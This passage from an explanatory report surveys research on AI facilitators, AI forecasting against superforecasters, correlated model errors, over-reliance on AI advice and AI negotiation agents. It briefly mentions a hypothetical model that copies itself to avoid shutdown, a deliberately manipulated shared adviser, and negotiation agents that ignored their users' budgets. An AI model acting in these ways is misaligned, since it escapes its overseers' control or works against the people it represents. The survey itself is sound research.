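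The discussions give some support to this reading. Six ratings of the best candidate were each known to only one member. Groups without a facilitator mentioned 1.7 of them on average. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3, a significant increase, but groups with private messages mentioned 1.9, which was not. Yet the two kinds of facilitated group did equally well, and both sent about 60% more messages expressing agreement than groups without a facilitator. Córdova and colleagues suggest that private messages may help a group act on the information it already has. That would help when the group has good information, but agreement has a drawback when it doesn't, because a lone dissenter may be the only person who is right.

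Several differences could explain why this experiment succeeded where Alsobay's did not. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5, and smaller groups, and they credit a design that targets known causes of failure. The devil's advocate may have mattered most, because sharing more facts helps little once a group has settled on a favourite. Separating these explanations would require running both facilitators on the same task.

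The comparison with human facilitators is weak here too. Córdova and colleagues had no human facilitators in their own experiment, and they point out that Alsobay's were participants who had been given the role. They also mention an earlier experiment in which professionals at one company developed product ideas. An AI "teammate" helped individuals working alone match the performance of teams, but teams with AI did not do significantly better than teams without it.

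A decision about a dangerous technology might resemble a hidden-profile task when the evidence is scattered among specialists. The gain-of-function dispute was different because the two sides still disagreed after hearing each other's arguments. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their facilitator would help a group with no decisive fact to uncover.

### Is agreement the right thing to aim for?

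Some critics think the Habermas Machine would be a mistake even if it worked perfectly. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, imagines citizens in separate pods who make policy by talking only to a machine. He doesn't think this counts as deliberation, because people learn what their opponents value by arguing with them face to face. The Habermas Machine experiments measured whether participants endorsed a statement, but not whether they came to trust or respect one another. He also worries that people will examine a statement less critically if they think the machine that wrote it is neutral.

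Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises the objections of two other critics, who go further into the theory. Volpe argues that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas. In Volpe's reading, Habermas thought that a certain kind of consensus must already exist for a proper discussion to take place, not that people should steer their discussions towards consensus. A system that searches for the most acceptable wording may therefore interfere with people's freedom to work out their views together. Palomo Hernández argues that such a system is never neutral, because its training data, target and voting rule all reflect somebody's idea of what deliberation is for.

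The invented flu example shows why the second objection matters. Draft A won because the machine counted rankings, but B would have won if the machine had counted strength of feeling or protected the unhappiest member. The winner therefore depended on a rule that someone had chosen before Ana, Ben or Chloe wrote anything.

The designers reply in the original paper that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view. It can set out a disagreement, and people may endorse it because they think it describes the disagreement fairly. In their 2026 paper, they add that every method of consulting the public sacrifices some participation, equality or deliberation, which the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. A referendum includes everyone equally but involves little discussion, while a citizens' assembly discusses an issue carefully but includes few people. Tessler and colleagues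 cite a reform of the American system for allocating donated kidneys, which came out of public consultation and was widely praised, but took 20 years. AI mediation might make that kind of consultation faster and open to more people.

They also treat the Habermas Machine's explicit voting rule as an advantage, since nobody can see how an ordinary chatbot weighs one person's opinion against another's. A group could replace the rule with one that gives minorities more weight. But this answers Palomo Hernández only in part, since somebody still has to choose the rule. The votes are also predictions, and language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, in which case even a fair rule would be applied to inaccurate votes.

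The designers concede much of the criticism that this is not really deliberation. According to The GovLab, Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative" at a public event in 2025 and accepted that it loses emotional cues and personal bonds. The 2026 paper leaves live discussion to human moderators or other AI systems. On this view, the machine is one part of a longer process, and Sætra's pods are an argument against using it alone.

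*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that did not aim for agreement. One person in an online political argument had an AI assistant that suggested better ways to phrase messages. The person could accept, change or ignore the suggestions. The other person reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views in public, though neither changed position on the policy. The AI tool improved something close to the respect that Sætra found missing.

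Zaghouani proposes changing the mediator's objective. Drafts would still gain points for being likely to win people's endorsement, but they would also gain points for reflecting each cluster of opinion, including small ones, and lose points for leaving out important criticisms. The weights given to these criteria can change which draft wins. Suppose a bland draft scores 0.9 for endorsement, 0.3 for minority views and 0.7 for omitted criticisms, while a blunter one scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1. The bland draft wins on endorsement alone, but the blunt draft wins by 1.4 to 0.5 if the three count equally, with omissions subtracted. Zaghouani wants participants' representatives and the facilitators to agree on a permitted range for the weights before the discussion starts.

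The design would also show participants where each clause came from by removing one person's contribution, rewriting the clause and measuring how much it changed. Anyone who thought a clause misrepresented them could challenge it, and people would have to approve the final text. This is a proposal for a system, with tests that somebody could run. The design would probably lower the endorsement scores that made the Habermas Machine look successful, because everyone is likely to dislike some part of a statement that names an unresolved conflict.

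A small experiment suggests that people draft policies differently when they can hear the reasons for others' views. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, asked 44 students to draft policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers. A model predicted how much each of 90 previously interviewed people would support a draft. All the students could revise their drafts and see how the predicted support changed, but only some could also listen to the interviewees explain their views in their own voices. Those students' drafts acknowledged more of the competing perspectives. However, the students worked alone, and the interviewees could not respond.

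## Tests of AI forecasting, and the danger of shared errors

Two governments can endorse the same statement about a dangerous technology and still disagree widely about how dangerous it is. An AI adviser that both trusted might give them a common estimate, which would help with several of the coordination failures in the formal models. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse disappears if everyone makes the same estimate of an action's benefits. They also discuss the mathematician Robert Aumann's proof that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they started from the same assumptions and know one another's conclusions. In practice, people start from different assumptions, and rivals have reasons to hide what they think.

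A shared adviser could avoid both problems if it forecast well and both sides consulted it, but rivals may prefer their own. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government. A founder of another company, Preseen, worries in the same article that "maybe Russia or China has better systems". A state that regards forecasting as a source of advantage is unlikely to share its system. Even separate systems can make the same mistakes if their developers built them on similar models and data.

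### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a laboratory will report an accident this year. If it does, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

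A forecaster's score on one question is weak evidence of skill, so tournaments average scores over many questions. On average, forecasters score best by giving the probability they believe.

### How AI forecasters stand in 2026

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with them on ForecastBench, an ongoing test with two kinds of question. According to Epoch AI, "market" questions come from prediction sites such as Polymarket, and software generates "dataset" questions from sources such as economic statistics.

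The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model in an earlier round, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). It projected that AI would catch up with them in late 2026. Language models had already overtaken ordinary members of the public, whose median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year.

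The projection was slightly too cautious. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. It was one of the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which often concern one-off events, so forecasting them takes more judgement than looking up a trend.

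"Indistinguishable" means only that there are too few data to rule out equal skill. The superforecasters also have not given predictions since 2024, so the institute uses statistics to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute concedes the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

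The human score also depends a lot on luck. *The copier line* finds that the superforecasters' result on market questions rests on 57 resolved questions, which count as much towards their overall score as 521 dataset questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster who adds random noise to perfect forecasts beats the perfect forecaster in 24% of 50-question tournaments. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, but three of them had fallen below by April as more questions resolved, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

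Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a more direct test. Each season it gives the same questions to ten professional forecasters and to AI bots, hides the professionals' answers from the bots, and compares the professionals' pooled forecast with that of the ten best bots. A negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
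| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the last two seasons is too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Nine of the ten had done so in the spring. When Metaculus (2026) launched the current version of the test in February, it projected that AI would overtake its general community of forecasters by April 2026 and its professionals by mid-2027.

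Bots also compete with the public in the seasonal Metaculus Cup. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winner. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

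Some papers claim that AI beat superforecasters earlier than this. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that these papers rely on backtesting, in which researchers ask a model about events that have already happened. The model may have learned the answer in training or may find it in a search, so the live tournaments are better evidence.

Overall, the best AI systems have done better than ordinary crowds in live tests and come close to the best people. They are also far cheaper. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one company, FutureSearch, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, every party to a dispute can afford advice, and many may buy it from the same few suppliers.

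### People forecasting with AI help

AI can also help people make their own forecasts. In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people answer forecasting questions with an AI assistant. Those with a strong model were about a quarter more accurate than a comparison group whose older model gave no numerical predictions. The researchers told one version of the strong model to follow good forecasting practice and another to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened before. In the main analysis, both versions improved accuracy by about the same amount.

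This may mean that any discussion with a capable model makes people think harder, or that people took useful facts from the bad adviser and ignored its conclusions. Schoenegger and colleagues also checked whether the assistants made the crowd's average less accurate by making people's forecasts more alike, and found no consistent evidence that they did.

Forecasters used to rely less on machine help. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* describes an experiment that predates modern chatbots, with questions such as the dollar value of the South Korean won. All the forecasters saw historical data, and some also saw a statistical model's prediction. Those who saw it rarely gave it much weight, and only the best forecasters relied on it when it was likely to do well. Today, top forecasters routinely use AI for research. A forecaster at Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he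 treats the company's system like another professional on his team.

### Why these scores say little about catastrophes

The questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved between January and May 2026. A typical question was how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Someone deciding whether to release an engineered virus needs a forecast of an event that may never have happened before, is unlikely in any one year and could be decades away. There are several reasons to doubt that skill at forecasting the tournament questions carries over to forecasting such an event.

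The Brier score barely penalizes the errors that matter most for rare events. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says f, the average penalty for the error is (f − p)². If the true chance of a disaster is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, the forecaster has understated the danger tenfold, but the average penalty is (0.001 − 0.01)², or 0.000081. In April 2026 the gap between superforecasters and the best AI on ForecastBench's market questions was 0.02, about 250 times as large. A tournament would need an enormous number of comparable rare events to detect the mistake, and no such record can exist for human extinction.

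Accuracy on short-term questions has so far been a poor guide to whom to believe about long-term risks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters to forecast threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Of its 172 questions, 38 have since resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between accuracy on those 38 questions and beliefs about risk by 2100.

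The same results show how badly good forecasters can do when a trend breaks. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and as individuals their members did no better than simply assuming that every trend would continue.

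Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* adds that the two groups largely agreed where there was good past data, as with global warming, and disagreed about things that had never happened, such as engineered pandemics. An AI forecaster that builds its answers from historical frequencies has the same difficulty with unprecedented events, however good it is at finding precedents.

Decisions also depend on conditional forecasts. A government choosing whether to support a pause, for example, needs to know how the risk would change if laboratories paused. These forecasts are harder to score because tournaments can check only those whose condition comes true. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts expected the systems to improve gradually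 but thought in November 2026 that they were still behind top superforecasters.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Governments that pause might suffer fewer disasters because they were already more careful, in which case pausing would predict safety without causing it.

A single probability can also hide how little anyone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one face and three other faces that might have stars. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. CSET argues that this kind of ignorance dominates AI risk, so analysts should report both how far the evidence supports a danger and how far it leaves the danger possible. An adviser that told two rivals "1/6 to 4/6" would also give them a common picture, but each could pick the end of the range that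 suited it.

### A test of whether more information brings agreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023. It recruited 22 people with opposed views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI. The 11 concerned participants were all experts. Staff at the project's funder and members of the effective altruism movement had recommended them.

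The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. The arguments may not have caused even that small convergence, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the new attention to AI risk among politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

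Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against one, that the groups had not engaged with or did not understand each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* was less convinced, because the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's arguments left out the point that group's own summary began with, that survival requires many things to go right.

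The next explanation was that the groups expected different things in the near future. To test it, participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find a model able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would worry more if evaluators found one, and concerned participants would worry less if years went by without one. Yet the participants' estimates implied that the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points.

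Even a good crux may change a forecast only a little. In the report's illustration, a sceptic who starts at 1% and gives the crux event a 20% chance might move to 3.37% if it happens and to 0.41% if it doesn't. Either way, the sceptic would still be far from the concerned group.

Expectations about the more distant future explained much more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, compared with the concerned group's 40%. The groups disagreed mainly about how soon the danger would come and how well society would respond.

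These differences reflected more general habits of thought. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the record of intelligent species driving others to extinction, as humans did with many large mammals. A commenter suggested that this contrast may come partly from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory to explain why it will happen.

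The project's 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how an average committee would respond to evidence. It also had no AI adviser. One with an outstanding forecasting record might have persuaded participants more than their opponents did. But it would have earned that record on short-term questions, where the two groups already largely agreed, and each side could still have doubted that the record was evidence of accuracy on questions about 2100.

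Unexpectedly, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. Such an adviser might therefore do more by first convincing a few people whom each side respects. The groups may also not need to agree on a number, since one sceptic wrote that a 1% risk and a 25% risk of such a disaster should lead to the same policy.

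### What happens when everyone follows one adviser

If rivals do come to trust the same adviser, though, perhaps because of its tournament scores, they risk correlated error, meaning mistakes they make together because they rely on the same source.

The five developers described earlier each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful technology safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one errs is 41%, and the chance that a majority errs is 0.9%. If all five follow one adviser with the same error rate, both chances become 10%.

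If the developers all follow the adviser on the same half of the questions and judge independently on the rest, the chance of a majority error is half of 10% plus half of 0.9%, or about 5%. The chance that at least one errs is half of 10% plus half of 41%, or about 25%. If each developer instead tosses a coin to decide whether to follow the adviser, both chances are slightly higher.

| How the developers judge | At least one errs | A majority errs |
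|---|---|---|
| All independently | 41% | 0.9% |
| All follow the adviser on half of the questions | 25% | 5% |
| Each tosses a coin on whether to follow the adviser | 30% | 6% |
| All always follow the adviser | 10% | 10% |

A shared adviser therefore restrains lone optimists but removes the protection of requiring a majority. Its effect on the risk of disaster depends on who can release the technology. If any developer can release it alone, an adviser reduces the risk as long as it errs less than 41% of the time, so even a mediocre one helps. Groups that already require a majority have more to lose from relying on an adviser, because it helps them only if it errs less than 0.9% of the time, which is less than one-eleventh as often as the people it advises.

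These figures assume an honest mistake. Somebody who deliberately manipulated a shared adviser could mislead all five developers at once.

### How alike are different models' mistakes?

Consulting several models would restore the protection of a majority vote if the models made their mistakes independently. With three independent models, each wrong 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three always erred together, the majority would still be wrong 10% of the time.

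*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Two models from the same family did so 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. More accurate models also tended to be more alike. A group that chooses the best model from each company may therefore get less variety than it expects.

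An earlier paper, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), compared 37 models' answers to an exam of more than 12,000 problems, each with ten possible answers. On 160 of the problems, every model answered incorrectly. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong answers, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one on a typical problem. Instead, all 37 gave the same wrong answer on one problem, and 36 of the 37 did so on six others.

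*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested how shared errors affect a majority vote. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but no one could have known in advance which model to believe.

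The comparison is a little unfair to voting, since the 15 models included weaker ones and nobody choosing an adviser knows for certain which is best. Exam questions may also exaggerate the problem, because their writers often include a tempting wrong answer. Forecasting offers some evidence that pooling works. In the Metaculus spring tournament, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Teams of 30 or more did worse than small ones, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The differences among small teams could be due to chance, but adding many weaker forecasters clearly didn't help.

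No one has measured how similar models' mistakes are on questions about catastrophic risk, because no one has the correct answers to check them against. But there is reason to expect correlated errors on these questions too, because the more accurate models resemble one another and their developers trained them on much of the same human writing.

### When people rely too much on advice

Correlated errors among models would matter less if people noticed them. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business problems to 758 management consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. GPT-4 made them faster and better at most of the work. But the researchers had designed one problem so that GPT-4 would probably give a plausible but wrong answer, and on that problem the consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. The consultants could have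 found the correct answer by reading the interviews supplied with the data.

Advice can also change how people judge later cases. In an experiment by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. They had a slight bias, answering "sad" 53% of the time. An AI system trained on their answers exaggerated this to 65%. New participants who saw the system's answers became more biased, while those who saw other people's answers did not.

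Both experiments used tasks with a known answer, so participants could in principle have caught the error. A committee that consults an AI about an unprecedented pathogen may not learn of an error for years.

### Feedback between models and their users' beliefs

The faces experiment went from people to machine and back only once. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider a loop that never stops. Companies train models on what people write, the models influence their users, and the companies train new models on what those users write next. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this loop could cause lock-in, in which a population settles on a false belief that is very hard to change.

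In one mathematical model, many people and one AI adviser try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person keeps making honest but imperfect measurements and tells the adviser their current belief. The adviser combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. This leads to double counting. For example, a biologist who thinks a virus is harmless tells the adviser so, and the adviser includes that opinion in its summary. The biologist reads the summary as independent confirmation, grows more confident and reports that greater confidence to the adviser.

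The loop's outcome depends on the number of people multiplied by the weight the adviser gives each person and the weight each person gives the adviser, where a weight of 1 means taking a reported belief at full strength. If this product is 1 or less, the loop dies out and everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the loop grows, and people's estimates settle on a false value while their confidence keeps growing.

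Suppose an adviser gives each of 20 officials a weight of 0.2. If the officials also give the adviser a weight of 0.2, the product is 20 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the errors fade. If they come to trust it more and raise their weight to 0.5, the product is 2, and the group locks in a mistake. This can happen even if the officials aren't gullible, since at 0.5 they still discount what the adviser tells them by half.

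The result depends on people not noticing that the adviser is repeating their own opinions. It also leaves out conversation between people and facts the AI learns independently, either of which could break the loop.

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the equations with a simulation of 100 agents run by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents began with opinions from real online debates on four political topics. In each round they consulted an "authority", another copy of the model, whose only information was the agents' own opinions. On every topic the agents' opinions lost most of their variety and ended up near one extreme. For example, after 200 rounds of discussing whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired sooner, a balanced group had moved to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Qiu and colleagues had told the agents how much to trust the authority and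 gave them no new evidence. The simulation shows what those assumptions lead to, whereas real people might lose interest, argue with one another or look up information.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, messages to GPT-4 became less varied over time, while messages to the cheaper GPT-3.5 became more varied.

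The more suggestive evidence comes from the dates when the service switched to a newer version of a model. If models absorb their users' ideas and repeat them, variety should fall faster after each update. On the main measure, the trend did turn downward after all three updates the researchers could examine. Among the heaviest users, the trend turned downward on all six measures of variety, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

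Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say that they don't know why the drops occurred. WildChat also records what people typed, not what they believed. Users may have started using an updated model for different tasks, and a narrower range of requests doesn't necessarily reflect a narrower range of beliefs. No one has yet observed a population locking in a false belief through AI. Still, the simulation and the data give some reason to worry about an AI adviser that learns from the same small group of officials it advises, because the feedback loop would be strongest there.

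### Keeping judgements apart

A group can keep much of the benefit of a good adviser if its members write down their own judgements before they see the advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. In one, people made their own decision first and could revise it after seeing the suggestion. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a committee might well abandon a rule that members record their judgements first.

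In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median of everybody's forecasts was a good deal more accurate than a typical individual's. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* tested advice from humans to models by showing GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human crowd's forecast after each had made its own. Both models became more accurate, but a simple average of the human forecast and the model's original one was more accurate still. Combining two separate judgements seems to lose less information than having one forecaster revise its judgement after seeing the other's.

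The five developers could use this to keep both kinds of protection by voting on their own first judgements and requiring both a majority and the adviser's approval for release. If the adviser's mistakes are independent of theirs, a harmful release gets through only when the majority and the adviser are both wrong, which happens about 0.09% of the time (0.9% × 10%). But the rule also blocks more safe releases. If everyone, including the adviser, has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe technology, it blocks about 11% of them, compared with 0.9% under the vote alone.

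Several advisers are better than one only if they differ. The Metaculus results suggest that a few strong systems work better than a large collection, and the highest-placed open-source bot in the spring deliberately included a model whose forecasts tended to differ from the others'. That was one developer's choice and doesn't prove that the variety helped. A group could test candidates on past questions and choose the ones that fail on different questions, even if this lowers average accuracy somewhat. An adviser working from different evidence, such as a human inspector, may add more than another language model.

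The case for recording dissent is also indirect. In the Colombian law test, the majority vote was wrong on about 16% of the questions, but on most of those at least one of the 15 models had the right answer. A report that listed the minority answers with their reasons would let a lawyer check them. The same applies to groups of people. The facilitators in the hiring experiment made groups more unanimous, so a dissenter's reasons could easily have been lost by the final vote. But most minority answers are wrong, and a committee would not have time to investigate them all.

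Review dates limit how long a shared mistake can last. Each review could cover the cruxes from the adversarial collaboration, with the parties writing down in advance how much a given finding by METR should change their estimates, then meeting once the result is known. Most of the collaboration's questions resolve in 2030. The 2022 tournament shows why reviews are useful, since its first results revealed within three years that forecasters had badly underestimated AI. But reviews may leave most disagreement in place, because the collaboration's participants expected even the best cruxes to close only a small part of theirs. Reviews also come too late for irreversible decisions, such as releasing a pathogen.

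## Designs and prototypes for AI-assisted negotiation and verification

Two laboratories that accept the same forecast of a danger can still want different safety agreements, because one may be in a hurry to release a product while the other has secrets to protect. Researchers have tested AI delegates that bargain over household goods and imaginary supply contracts, but the full system that rivals would need to negotiate a safety agreement exists only in outline. Engineers have begun building small pilot versions of the equipment that would check whether rivals keep such an agreement.

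### How two laboratories could bargain through AI

Forethought's 2026 design gives each party its own AI delegate and adds a neutral mediator between them. A negotiation would go roughly like this:

1. Each party tells its delegate openly what it wants. The delegate also reads background documents and asks about anything that remains unclear.
2. The delegate works out what the other side probably wants and chooses a strategy.
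3. The mediator talks to the delegates, or directly to the people they represent. It can hear confidential information from one side without passing it to the other.
4. The mediator searches for deals that everyone would think well of and proposes them to the delegates.
5. If something important comes up and a delegate isn't sure what its party would think, it goes back and asks.
6. Each delegate brings its party a proposal, with an explanation of the compromises and of why it would be hard to get more. The people then accept or refuse.

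A trusted third party would run the AI mediator. When more is at stake, the mediator might instead use published code with cryptographic protection, so that nobody has to trust an operator. Forethought suggests practising on small disputes, such as what temperature to keep an office.

Suppose two laboratories, Alder and Birch, have agreed in principle to pause. They still have to settle how long the pause will last, from 3 to 9 months, and how much inspectors may see. Alder wants 3 months and wide inspection, while Birch wants 9 months and narrow inspection, covering only its largest training runs. Each divides 100 points between the two issues according to how much it cares about them. Alder gives 80 points to the length of the pause and 20 to inspection, while Birch gives 30 to length and 70 to inspection. On each issue, an outcome halfway between the two positions earns each laboratory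 half its points.

| Agreement | Alder's points | Birch's points |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months, medium inspection | 50 | 50 |
| 3 months, narrow inspection | 80 | 70 |
| About 3.5 months, narrow inspection | 73 | 73 |

If Alder and Birch split the difference on each issue, they get 50 points each. A mediator that knows both sets of priorities can find a much better deal, in which each side gives way on the issue it cares about less. The deal in the second row produces the most points in total, while the one in the last row produces a few points fewer but divides them equally. Alder and Birch would have to decide beforehand whether the mediator should aim for the highest total or an equal split.

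Alder and Birch could find the same trade by talking frankly, but Alder would then reveal how badly it wants a short pause, and Birch could demand more in return.

Birch can still lie to the mediator. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mediator can always get honest answers and also complete every worthwhile deal. Suppose the mediator aims to give both sides equal scores, and Birch claims that the length of the pause is worth 60 points to it and inspection only 40. The mediator then proposes a pause of about 4.7 months with narrow inspection. Birch's true score rises from 73 to 79, and Alder's falls to 57. Alder's managers would probably still approve the deal, since they would get only 50 by splitting the differences.

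A bigger lie would backfire. If Birch claimed that length was worth 90 points to it, the mediator would conclude that Birch cared more about length than Alder did, and would offer a pause of about 6.5 months with wide inspection. That is worth only 18 points to Birch. Since Birch doesn't know Alder's priorities, it can't tell how much it can safely exaggerate.

### What happened when AI delegates bargained

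AI delegates are good at reaching deals. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conduct 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. Only the buyer knew the expected demand for the product. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available value, before losses from delay. They took about three rounds on average, while perfectly rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. The experiment reduced the value with each extra round, so delay destroyed 21% to 34% of the total. Liang and Xu treat this penalty as a stress test, since software can exchange offers very quickly.

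The weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. Mid-range models did so in 0.6%, and the best models never did. A simple program could check each supply contract for a loss before anyone signed it. A laboratory couldn't check an agreement to pause as easily, because no formula gives the value of a month's delay.

The choice of model also affected who got the better deal. When a model bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer's share of the gains averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. More capable models did not reliably get a larger share. Alibaba's best model was the worst seller against other companies' models and kept only 27% of the gains. The strongest influence was how patient each delegate was instructed to be, which accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced.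 So even with a neutral mediator, Alder might get worse terms than Birch because it had chosen a different supplier or written different instructions.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Each employee had $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

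Anthropic also ran three simulated copies of the market. In two of them, it secretly gave each person a 50% chance of having a weaker model as their agent. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. The stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65, and the weaker one sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the deals equally fair whichever model made them. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one of these two markets and the weaker one in the other, 11 preferred their results with the weaker one. The participants were Anthropic employees who had volunteered to trade with colleagues, so they had less reason than rivals would to look for a bad deal.

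*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a similar disadvantage for people with weaker agents in simulated consumer markets. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that some agents in that experiment ignored their user's budget, and others failed to agree on deals that would have suited both sides. Its own bargaining games suggest that biases behind such failures persist in the most advanced models.

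*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an international competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then conducted more than 180,000 negotiations. Agents instructed to be warm, for example by showing gratitude, reached more deals. Dominant agents got more for themselves when they reached a deal, but they created less value for the two sides together. One entry ranked near the top at both creating and claiming value by preparing at length before each negotiation and hiding its preparation from its opponent. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations, and its opponents were among the most satisfied.

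Anthropic found no significant benefit from telling agents to bargain aggressively. But the markets were different, and in Anthropic's the agents traded with each other on behalf of colleagues who mostly wanted to get rid of things they no longer needed.

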